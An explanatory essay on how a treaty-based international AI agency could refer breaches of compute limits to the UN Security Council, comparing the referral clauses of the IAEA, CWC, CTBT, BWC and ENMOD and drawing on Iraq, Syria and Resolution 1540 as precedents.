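# Referral clauses linking an international AI agency to the UN Security Council

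## What a referral clause is and what the Security Council can do with one

A referral clause is a treaty provision that allows or obliges someone to bring a breach, or a suspected breach, before the United Nations Security Council ("the Council"). Arms control treaties contain such clauses because the bodies that inspect laboratories and factories can often find a violation but can seldom stop one. The Council is the only international body that can authorise force or order every member of the United Nations to impose sanctions.

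An agreement on artificial intelligence would have the same gap. Suppose a group of states agreed to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may train, and set up an agency to check compliance. If the agency found that a state had broken the limit, it would need a body to refer the finding to. No such agency exists, but Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that proposals are common for international institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance or detect unauthorised AI development.

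Most of the models for drafting a referral clause come from four organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is meant to monitor compliance with a ban on nuclear explosions adopted in 1996. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a list have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, and is the only one of the four to which the Council can send cases.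 Another model is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspectorate, so its member states have to make any complaints themselves.

### How the Council votes

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter of the United Nations, each Council member has one vote, and a decision needs at least nine votes to pass. On all but procedural matters, those votes must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can veto a proposal that the other fourteen members support. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

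The requirement of nine votes in favor gets less attention than it should. Seven members can defeat any proposal by abstaining, and even when the five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members.

The Charter doesn't list procedural matters, but it groups several articles under the heading "Procedure". These cover when and where the Council meets, which subsidiary organs it sets up, what rules it adopts and which outsiders may join a discussion. So a permanent member could not veto a meeting on an AI agency's report, but it could veto almost anything the Council might then do about it.

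Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes. If either were accused of breaking an AI agreement, it would have to abstain on a recommendation to settle the matter but could then veto sanctions against itself. The abstention rule applies only to a party to a "dispute", while other articles of the Charter also mention a "situation", which has no parties. If an agency made a finding against a state and no other state accused it, that state could argue that the matter was a situation and keep its vote.

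### From a discussion to sanctions

The Council's powers rest on Articles 24 and 25 of the UN Charter. Under Article 24, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. If these duties conflict with a state's duties under another treaty, Article 103 gives priority to the Charter.

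A hypothetical case helps explain the Council's powers. An AI agency's governing board finds that a state has trained a system above an agreed limit and reports the state to the Council.

The Council takes up the report by a procedural vote. It could have considered the matter without the report, because Article 35 allows any UN member to bring to the Council any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction. If the matter counts as a dispute and the accused state has no seat on the Council, the Council must invite it to take part in the discussion, without a vote. The Council may then investigate under Article 34, but only to determine whether the matter is likely to endanger international peace and security. The Charter does not require it to decide whether the state broke the AI agreement. If the Council stays within Chapter VI, it can recommend a way of settling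 the matter or the terms of a settlement, but the state may reject the recommendation without breaching the Charter.

To compel anyone, the Council has to pass through Article 39. Its members must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of the three. Whether an oversized training run amounts to a threat to the peace would be a judgement for the fifteen members, and the veto applies to it. Once they have made the determination, several things become possible:

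- Article 40 allows the Council to call for provisional measures before it settles on anything more. In the invented case it might call on the state to halt the training run, without prejudice to the state's claim that the run was lawful.
- Article 41 covers measures short of force, among them a complete or partial break in economic relations, transport, communications and diplomatic ties. The list is open-ended. An embargo on AI chips would fit inside it, and so, probably, would cutting the state off from computing centres abroad.
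- Article 42 covers force, including blockade. The Council need not try sanctions first, as long as it considers that they would be inadequate.

Article 39 allows the Council either to "make recommendations" or to "decide" what measures to take. Governments can keep selling chips if the Council only recommends an embargo, but if it decides on one under Chapter VII, Article 25 obliges all UN members to apply it, including those that never joined the AI agreement. Each government must then implement the sanctions at home and report back, as Wasil and colleagues note, so even a binding decision depends on national customs officers and export licences.

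Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can also impose enforcement measures despite a state's likely objection that the matter is domestic. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and a government could plausibly claim that this covers what it computes on its own soil. But the bar does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

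### What a referral adds

None of those steps depended on a referral clause. The Council draws its powers from the Charter and is not a party to the treaties that contain such clauses, so those treaties cannot enlarge its powers or oblige it to use them. The Council could take up a dangerous AI project in response to a letter from one government, or at the request of the UN Secretary-General, who under Article 99 may raise any matter he thinks may threaten peace and security.

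The Council decides by vote whether a threat exists, and the Charter offers no appeal if the vote fails, although the wording of Article 39, that the Council "shall determine" whether there is a threat, reads like a duty. The Council also has not treated referrals as binding. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes two cases, Romania and Libya, in which the IAEA's Board of Governors reported a state "for information purposes only". The Council understood that it was not being asked to act and took no action.

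A referral gives the Council a finding, a file containing the technical record behind it, and an item for the agenda. The finding is probably worth the most. Without one, Council members would be arguing over an accusation with little to go on except rival governments' intelligence, and few of them could check it in a field as technical as AI. The agenda item matters less than it sounds, since the Council adopts its own rules and agenda, though its members would find it awkward to leave off a formal report from a treaty body.

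An agency's finding may not be neutral, because the people who vote on it represent governments. Findlay observes that support on the IAEA's board for findings of non-compliance has declined steadily from case to case. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in September 2026 the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against. They could not block the decision, because the board has no veto, but both have a veto in the Council.

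Referral is weak, but it is the main enforcement tool such agencies have. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) identifies reporting to the Council, the General Assembly and the member states as the IAEA's key means of enforcement. Under the IAEA Statute, the board can also suspend technical assistance and call for the return of nuclear material, and the agency's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Wasil and colleagues therefore slightly understate the agency's powers when they write that it has no authority to take action directly, though these measures will have little effect on a state that can do without the assistance.

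### The parts of a clause

Whoever drafts a referral clause has seven things to settle.

- Who refers. It may be the agency's governing board, the full conference of its members, its director-general or a single state. For a board, the voting rule matters as much as the name. The IAEA board decides by a majority of those present and voting. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members for a decision of substance, which makes 28 votes. On the IAEA's 35-member board the OPCW rule would require 24, and the Iran resolution of September 2026 would have failed by one vote.
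- The trigger, meaning the fact or finding that must exist before anyone may or must refer. Drafters need to keep separate some steps that are easy to run together. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the IAEA procedure so that inspectors report to the director-general, the director-general passes the report to the board, and the board makes a formal finding. Informing the Council is a further step.
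- Whether the referring body "shall" or "may" act.
- Which UN organs receive the referral. The General Assembly has no veto, which makes it an attractive second address. It can only recommend, however, and under Article 12 of the Charter it may not do even that while the Council is dealing with the matter, unless the Council asks.
- What evidence goes with it. The CWC calls for "relevant information and conclusions", so the Executive Council has to send its reasoning as well as its verdict.
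- By when. None of the five provisions compared below sets a deadline for the referral itself.
- What happens to the accused state in the meantime. Under *Article XII* of the CWC, for example, the conference of member states may restrict or suspend a state's rights if it fails to put things right within a specified time, and may recommend collective measures where serious damage to the purpose of the treaty may result.

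People commonly speak of "referring" a state to the Council, but the treaties usually use a different verb. Findlay points out that the IAEA's legal documents never use "refer" in this sense, only "report". The table gives the operative words of the IAEA Statute, of *Article VIII* and *Article XII* of the CWC, and of the test-ban and biological weapons treaties. It follows the article-by-article analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article V* for the test-ban treaty, and the summary in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* for the BWC.

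| Provision | Who acts | Verb | Condition | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, XII.C | Board of Governors | "shall report" | Non-compliance that the board finds to have occurred | All IAEA members, the Council and the General Assembly |
| CWC, VIII.36 | Executive Council | "shall" bring directly to the attention of | "particular gravity and urgency" | The General Assembly and the Council |
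| CWC, XII.4 | Conference of the States Parties | "shall" bring to the attention of | "particular gravity" | The General Assembly and the Council |
| CTBT, V.4 | Conference or, if the case is urgent, Executive Council | may bring to the attention of | A concern about compliance | The United Nations, with no organ named |
| BWC, VI | Any state party | may lodge a complaint | An alleged breach by another party | The Council |

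On paper, the IAEA has the strictest clause and the BWC one of the loosest. In practice, "shall" is less binding than it looks, because the body that must refer a case also decides whether the condition for referral is met. The IAEA board must report the non-compliance it finds, but nobody can make it find any, and even a finding has not led straight to a report. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but reporting the breach took a separate resolution in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The agreements under which the IAEA inspects individual states also use a weaker verb. In the model text quoted by UNIDIR, the board "may" make the reports that the Statute describes. The CWC requires referral in cases of "particular gravity" but does not define the phrase in either article, so each body responsible for referral decides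 which cases qualify.

Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute provides a second route to the Security Council, which drafters tend to overlook. The agency "shall notify" the Council whenever its activities raise questions within the Council's competence, even if no one has been found to have broken a rule. A similar clause could be useful for AI, since a dangerous system might appear in a state that had kept to every limit in the agreement.

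The test-ban clause permits referral but never requires it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its negotiators recognised that calling a special meeting of the full conference could cause considerable delay, so they let the smaller Executive Council go directly to the United Nations in urgent cases. They left the choice of UN organ open, expecting that a suspected nuclear test would go to the Security Council.

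Under the BWC, a state "may" lodge a complaint with the Security Council but doesn't have to. This procedure still puts the fewest obstacles between an accusation and the Council, because no board has to vote. Russia used it after invading Ukraine in 2022 to lodge a complaint about biological activities there. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes the complaint as part of a disinformation campaign. A board vote would have slowed that complaint, but it would slow a true one just as much.

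## Choosing the agency's foundation: a treaty or a Council resolution

States can found an international agency by treaty, as they did with the IAEA and the OPCW. The Security Council can also create a body by resolution, and did so three times between 1991 and 2015 to investigate banned weapons in Iraq and Syria.

A treaty agency depends on its members' consent. It has no rights over states that don't join, but it can keep working when the Security Council's members disagree. An agency created by the Council doesn't need the consent of the state it inspects, because the Council's decisions bind every UN member. It also has little need for a referral clause, since it reports to the Council. Its weakness is that the Council writes its mandate and can let it lapse.

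### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq

The UN Security Council created its first weapons inspectorate after the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April by twelve votes to one with two abstentions, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the sites and supervise the destruction. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held, but UNSCOM could also choose undeclared sites to inspect. The formal ceasefire took effect only once Iraq accepted these terms, and a ban on Iraqi exports stayed in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

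UNSCOM started quickly. According to its *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April, an agreement on the inspectors' immunities took effect on 14 May, and the first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June, 67 days after the vote. By UNSCOM's own count, it supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty) and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also oversaw the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main plant of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had at first denied having.

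A UN panel concluded in 1999 that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, though important questions remained open, the Arms Control Association reported. The panel was not wholly independent, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM never certified that Iraq had disarmed. The inspectors could not account for everything because Iraq had destroyed some weapons without inspectors present and concealed others, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the Iraq war.

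UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999) describes how its work ended. Iraq stopped the disarmament inspections in August 1998 and all remaining work on 31 October. The Council unanimously condemned Iraq's decision five days later. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November and sent them back on 17 November, after Iraq had promised full cooperation. In December Iraqi officials kept one team waiting for 45 minutes outside a site that turned out to be empty. On 15 December the chairman reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. He withdrew his staff the next day, the United States and the United Kingdom began air strikes, and UNSCOM did no further work in Iraq.

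The Council's members agreed to condemn Iraq but disagreed on what to do next. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament before any easing of sanctions, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. In an assessment, the Washington Institute blamed the Council's members, particularly the United States, for failing to support the resolutions they had passed.

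The Council took a year to agree on a successor to UNSCOM, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for it on 17 December 1999, while China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* required Iraq to give UNMOVIC immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle it wished to inspect and any official it wished to interview. The Council reserved the right to approve UNMOVIC's head, organisational plan and work programme. The resolution also made the staff international civil servants, who may not take instructions from governments. That rule addressed a weakness of UNSCOM, which American intelligence had used to spy on Iraq, according to US newspaper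 reports in January 1999.

Resolution 1284 gives drafters an example of how sanctions can return without a Council vote. The Council offered to suspend most civilian sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days. If the head of UNMOVIC or of the IAEA later reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day after the report, unless the Council decided otherwise. No permanent member could therefore have used its veto to shield Iraq from the return of sanctions. The mechanism was never tested because the Council never suspended the sanctions.

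UNMOVIC had wider rights on paper than UNSCOM, but Iraq let it in only in November 2002, nearly three years after the Council created it, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNSCOM had started work within ten weeks because Iraq had just lost a war and wanted a ceasefire. UNMOVIC's inspectors left in March 2003, days before the invasion, and the Council closed the commission in June 2007 with resolution 1762.

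UNMOVIC remained in existence for more than four years after its inspections ended, because neither resolution 687 nor resolution 1284 gave the inspectorate an expiry date. Closing it took a new decision by the UN Security Council, which any permanent member could have vetoed. The Council had stated this principle in April 1991 for the observers it sent to the border between Iraq and Kuwait. Resolution 689 noted that only a further Council decision could end their mission and promised a review every six months. When a mandate is open-ended but regularly reviewed, a permanent member can use its veto to protect the inspectors.

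### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

The UN Security Council did set an expiry date for the body it created to investigate chemical attacks in Syria. By 2015 an OPCW fact-finding mission had concluded that someone was using chlorine as a weapon there, but it had no mandate to determine who. The Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, adopted unanimously, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

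The mechanism combined a treaty agency's expertise with the Council's power to compel. It investigated who was behind an incident only after the OPCW mission had determined that the incident involved, or probably involved, chemical weapons. The mission had to hand over its evidence, including medical records and interview tapes, and the mechanism could also examine other material. Syria had to give the mechanism access to places, people and materials wherever there were reasonable grounds to believe that access was justified. The mechanism reported to the Council and merely informed the OPCW's Executive Council. Its mandate ran for one year, and the Council could extend it.

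The Council renewed the mandate in 2016, but Russia vetoed the next renewal on 24 October 2017, Reuters reported. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, explains that Russia left open changing its mind after seeing the mechanism's next report. That report blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a major sarin attack. On 16 November eleven members voted to extend the mandate for another year, but Russia vetoed the extension. A rival draft that Russia supported won four votes. The next day Japan proposed an extension of 30 days. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and Bolivia voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). The mandate expired at midnight.

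Russia argued that the mechanism's methods were fundamentally flawed. Because the mandate had an expiry date, Russia did not have to persuade anyone. Under an open-ended mandate, it would have needed nine votes to close or change the mechanism, and its own draft had received four.

The OPCW still existed, and no state has a veto in its conference of member states. In June 2018, seven months after a single veto had ended the previous body for attributing chemical attacks in Syria, the conference gave that task to the OPCW itself. SIPRI records the vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) rejected the decision and argued that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a body it had not set up, but Russia could not block the decision.

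### Resolution 1540: rules for every state, without inspectors

The Council can also write general rules and leave states to apply them, as it did in April 2004 with resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *United Nations Security Council* (2026), orders all states to deny such groups any support, to pass and enforce laws against their activities, and to control the relevant materials through measures such as border checks and export licences. A committee of all fifteen Council members receives states' reports on what they have done, but there are no inspectors. The resolution also says that it must not be read as altering the existing weapons treaties or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

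Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observes that Security Council resolutions like 1540 create law much faster than treaties do, but that the effect of 1540 would depend largely on whether its committee and supportive states could get others to apply it. President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in September 2003, and the Council adopted it about seven months later. The Chemical Weapons Convention was still under negotiation in 1991, when resolution 687 urged its early conclusion, and it took effect only in 1997.

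Many governments shared the resolution's aim but objected to the Council making law to achieve it. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* summarises the debate six days before the vote. India warned that lawmaking by the Council under Chapter VII could upset its balance with the General Assembly. South Africa called it unjust and unsustainable for the Council to dictate changes to national legal systems. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments, and Algeria asked for treaty negotiations alongside the resolution. Britain replied that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that any enforcement would require a new decision.

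Pakistan's ambassador raised the objection that matters most for AI at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), arguing that the Council cannot enforce the obligations of the five members that hold both nuclear weapons and vetoes. He had just voted for the resolution, and he then announced that Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites.

The legal objection to the Security Council making general rules looks weaker than the political one. Article 25 of the UN Charter makes no exception for such rules, and all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540. But it won those votes partly because its requirements were so limited. It targeted non-state actors, left states' own weapons programmes alone and did not provide for inspections. A resolution that imposed inspections on every country's data centres would be much harder to pass.

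An AI version of Resolution 1540 also could not simply reuse the term "non-state actor", which the resolution defines as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A company that trains a powerful model under a government licence would arguably fall outside that definition, and companies do most of the frontier work. The drafters would have to name the activity they wanted states to control, whoever carried it out.

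### Comparing the two foundations

The table sets the two foundations side by side. The figures on the IAEA's leadership come from Wasil and colleagues.

| | Treaty agency | Body created by the Council |
|---|---|---|
| States outside the agreement | Owe it nothing | Must comply if the Council so decides |
| Inspection rights | Limited to what members negotiated | As wide as the Council chooses, but the state may still refuse entry |
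| Funding | Members' contributions | Whatever the Council arranges; it charged UNMOVIC's full costs to Iraq |
| Independence | Members choose the head; at the IAEA this takes two-thirds of the board and the approval of the General Conference | The Council approved UNMOVIC's head and work programme |
| Speed of creation | Usually years | Days or months for the resolution; UNMOVIC then waited almost three years for entry |
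| Exposure to a single veto | None in the Council's sense, though a treaty can create its own | At creation, at any renewal and at any widening of the mandate |

The funding model for Iraq's inspections would be hard to repeat. The UN paid for them from Iraqi oil revenue that it already held in escrow. An AI agency would struggle to make a major economy pay for inspections it opposed. Contributions from treaty members are more dependable, although a large contributor can still withhold its share.

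A treaty can be slower to take effect and easier for individual states to block than the table suggests. The nuclear test-ban treaty has been kept out of force since 1996 by its requirement that 44 named states ratify it. An AI treaty should require a particular state's ratification only if the treaty would be pointless without that state, which may be true only of the United States and China.

The permanent members would almost certainly treat the creation of a Council inspectorate with compulsory access as a matter of substance, which would make it subject to veto. The Charter does list the creation of subsidiary organs under procedure, and in 1959 the Council created a subcommittee on Laos by a procedural vote, over Soviet objections. But that body had no power to compel anyone.

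A treaty agency, by contrast, risks its members leaving or ceasing to cooperate. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The Council has tried to discourage states from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In resolution 1887 of 2009, also in the NPT Briefing Book, it undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. An AI treaty could include the rule on earlier breaches in its own text, so that the rule would not depend on the Council's support.

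### Giving a treaty agency extra powers

The two foundations can also be combined. In Iraq the Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which already had a safeguards agreement with Iraq under the NPT. Such an agreement lets inspectors check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it does not let them confiscate the material or destroy equipment. Resolution 687 gave the IAEA those powers in Iraq and let it inspect undeclared sites that UNSCOM selected. The Council kept this division of labour in resolution 715 later in 1991. UNSCOM chose additional sites and provided support, while the IAEA carried out its own monitoring plan.

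Under this arrangement, the IAEA removed all known weapon-usable material from Iraq and reported in February 1999 that it saw no sign of meaningful amounts left, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA added that it could not be certain that no material was hidden.

The IAEA's staff left Iraq together with UNSCOM's in December 1998, and the extra powers the Council had given the agency went unused. But the IAEA could still use its ordinary treaty rights, and in January 2000 its inspectors returned to check the nuclear material covered by Iraq's safeguards agreement. Although this job was far narrower than their Council mandate, it was more than UNSCOM or UNMOVIC could do in Iraq at the time.

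The Joint Investigative Mechanism was also a hybrid, but the Council gave the new powers to a separate body, which closed when its mandate ended. Giving extra powers directly to the treaty agency, as in Iraq, would be safer because the agency would keep its staff and records if the Council withdrew those powers. The treaty for an AI agency should allow the agency to accept additional tasks from the Council and specify who pays for them and who receives the reports. Without such a provision, a member that disliked a mandate could claim that the agency had no authority to carry it out, much as Russia did at the OPCW in 2018. The Council's resolution should grant the powers without an expiry date and provide for regular reviews.

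This hybrid is available only when the Council agrees to it. Iraq in 1991 was an unusually easy case because it was a defeated aggressor that no permanent member was willing to protect. The Council's referrals to the ICC face the same constraint, since it refers one situation at a time and only when no permanent member blocks the referral.

The Council could settle some questions in advance, though. In resolution 1540 it affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. In resolution 1887 it insisted that any breach of non-proliferation duties be brought before it, so that it can judge whether the breach threatens peace. A similar resolution on AI, passed when no particular state was accused, would support the treaty's referral clause and make it harder to argue later that a dangerous training run is not the Council's concern.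 The permanent members could still veto the Council's response to such a run.

### Which foundation suits an AI agency

Most frontier AI developers today are in countries that are permanent members of the Council, chiefly the United States and China. While that remains true, the agency needs a treaty. A Council body could inspect American or Chinese laboratories only if both governments let the resolution pass, and if its mandate had to be renewed, either could veto each renewal. Under a treaty, both would consent once. Inspectors could then report and the governing board could vote without their further permission, until one of them withdrew. The treaty would not make it easier for the Council to punish a permanent member, but the agency could record a finding that the accused state could not veto.

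The leading AI states would probably want something in return for joining. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. A similar arrangement may be needed to get the United States and China to join, and it would be a much smaller concession than a veto.

If frontier development shifted mainly to states without vetoes, the case for a Council resolution would be stronger. The Council could bind a state that refused to join any treaty and could order inspections with rights no state would accept in a negotiation. But a permanent member can still protect a state that has no veto, as Russia did when its veto ended the chemical weapons investigation in Syria. Before relying on the Council, a drafter would have to ask whether any permanent member had a reason to protect the host state, and whether that state could be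 compelled to admit inspectors. Even then, the permanent technical staff would be safer in a treaty agency, which could take on the Council's mandate for a particular state, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

Most plausible futures lie between these two cases, with a few permanent members in the lead and other states some way behind. The leading states could then sign a treaty among themselves, while the Council adopted a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, requiring all other UN members to license large training runs and control exports of advanced chips. The permanent members could agree to such a resolution fairly easily, because most of its new burdens would fall on others. India, South Africa and Pakistan would recognise the arrangement from the 2004 resolution, and it would be easier to defend if the leading states had already accepted inspections themselves.

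## Deciding who may refer: a state, the agency, or both

States that set up an AI agency by treaty have to decide who may refer a suspected breach to the Security Council. They can allow state complaints, in which one government accuses another and supplies its own evidence, agency referrals, in which the governing board votes to send on what its inspectors have found, or both. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) allows only state complaints because it has no agency.

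Article 35 of the UN Charter already lets any UN member bring a dispute to the Security Council, so governments could make accusations there even if an AI treaty left out state complaints. A complaint clause is useful only if it adds something to that right, such as a duty on the accused state to cooperate or a technical check of the evidence.

### How the BWC and ENMOD clauses work

Under Article V of the BWC, the parties commit to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems with the treaty. In 1986 and 1991 they agreed on procedures for a formal consultative meeting of all parties. Such a meeting decides by consensus, so the accuser and the accused can each block a conclusion, as Zanders points out in The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*. Cuba requested the first one in 1997, after accusing the United States of spraying a crop-eating insect over Cuban farmland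 from an aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*, the meeting ended inconclusively, without establishing a direct causal link between the alleged attack and the infestation.

Article VI takes an accusation to the Security Council, in four steps:

1. A party that "finds" another party in breach may lodge a complaint. It does not have to consult under Article V first.
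2. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it.
3. The Council may start an investigation.
4. If it does, every party has to cooperate, including the accused.

Under the BWC, nobody checks the evidence between the complaint and the Council's decision. The treaty sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be, and it leaves open who would investigate, what they could inspect and how long they would have. The parties never filled these gaps, as a senior UN disarmament official, Adedeji Ebo, told the Council in October 2022. The duty to cooperate begins only once the Council has voted for an investigation, and lawyers generally treat that vote as a matter of substance, which a permanent member can veto.

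The United Nations' *Convention on the prohibition of military or any other hostile use* (1978), known as ENMOD, bans states from manipulating natural processes, such as the weather, as a weapon. Its Article V repeats the BWC's complaint procedure almost word for word but adds a Consultative Committee of Experts to fill part of the gap. If any party requests the committee, the UN Secretary-General must convene it within a month. Each party may appoint an expert, and the experts can ask governments and international organisations for information. The committee then sends all parties a summary of its findings of fact.

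The committee may not vote on matters of substance, and its summary must include every view the experts presented. If the accuser's expert and the accused state's expert disagree, the summary will contain both accounts and no decision between them. The experts have no right to enter a site. A state can complain to the Council without waiting for them.

ENMOD's wording is better than the BWC's in one respect, and an AI treaty should use it. ENMOD lets a state complain if it "has reason to believe" that another is in breach, whereas the BWC lets it complain if it "finds" a breach. A government with no access to a foreign data centre can rarely find a breach there, but chip purchases, power use or a defector's account might give it reason to believe one had occurred.

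### Russia's complaint against the United States and Ukraine

Russia became the first state to use Article VI of the BWC on 24 October 2022, when it lodged a complaint against the United States and Ukraine. People often write that no state has ever used the article, but this is out of date.

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed to have found evidence of American military biological laboratories there. It raised the claim at three formal Security Council meetings between March and May. In June it sent written questions to the United States and Ukraine, then requested a consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, the second in the treaty's history.

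The parties met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. Russia presented four main items: an American patent that it said could be used in biological warfare, collections of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone able to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and US funding for Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine disputed all of them.

In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos used the written statements to work out each participant's position. Only 89 of the treaty's 185 parties attended, along with Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia was the only state to allege a breach. Eight others supported its use of the procedure and thought it had raised questions that the two governments should answer, 42 rejected the allegations, 12 took neither side, and 25 published no view. The meeting ended without consensus.

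Russia submitted its complaint, document S/2022/796, seven weeks after the meeting opened. It ran to more than 300 pages, but Lentzos found that the evidence was the same as in Geneva. Russia attached a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which had no Council seat. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would work.

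Some Council members asked Russia to spell out the commission's mandate, structure and procedures, because these would set a precedent. Russia held two rounds of negotiations and then put the text forward unchanged, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The three negative votes did not count as vetoes, because the draft received only two of the nine votes it needed. Zanders infers from the Council president's wording that the vote was procedural, but the president would use the same wording for any draft that got fewer than nine votes.

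### Why the elected members abstained

Nine of the ten members that abstained explained why in the UN Security Council's *9180th meeting* (2022). Albania, Brazil, Ghana, Ireland, Mexico and Norway considered the evidence insufficient. Norway's delegate added that the documents Russia had supplied pointed to legitimate, peaceful cooperation.

The other three made procedural arguments. India wanted the parties to settle the matter through consultation. Kenya wanted an impartial investigation by a secretariat that all sides trusted. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an Article VI investigation and how it should run. Gabon did not speak, though six days earlier it had called for an independent inquiry. Lentzos concludes that thirteen Council members thought the allegations lacked evidence, but the statements made that day support this conclusion for only nine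 members, including the three that voted against.

Even the members that rejected the evidence did not agree on a standard for it. Mexico asked for "credible evidence", Ghana for "a compelling prima facie case" and Norway for "probable cause". None of these phrases appears in Article VI. A drafter should choose one standard and define it. The standard should be low, because an investigation is meant to obtain evidence that the accuser can't get alone.

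Some of the objections would have applied even if the complaint had been true. Mexico's delegate thought it unrealistic to set up a commission, investigate and report within 28 days, and argued that Russia should not judge its own case. Norway objected that the complaining state had also drafted the resolution. An AI treaty could address these points in advance with an annex that sets out how to choose investigators, what they may examine and how long they have. The Council could ignore the annex, but a complaining state could propose it as a ready-made mandate, and hesitant members would have one less reason to abstain.

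Several members, including India, Brazil and China, used the debate to call for binding verification under the BWC. Talks on strengthening the treaty have continued since. In November 2024, Kazakhstan submitted a draft for a biological agency that would assist with any investigation the Council ordered after an Article VI complaint (Kazakhstan 2024). The agency would not have helped with Russia's complaint, which the Council never agreed to investigate. In June 2026 UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, still described Article VI in its original terms, but its summary of the treaty's articles would not show whether the talks of 2025 and 2026 had produced an informal understanding on procedure.

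### The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain

If Russia's draft had attracted nine votes, the United States could have vetoed an investigation of itself. In principle, Article 27(3) of the Charter prevents this, because it requires parties to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which contains the Council's power to investigate. Russia's draft contained no Chapter VII language, so there is a good argument that the rule applied to both Russia, as the accuser, and the United States, as the accused. Both voted, and nobody objected.

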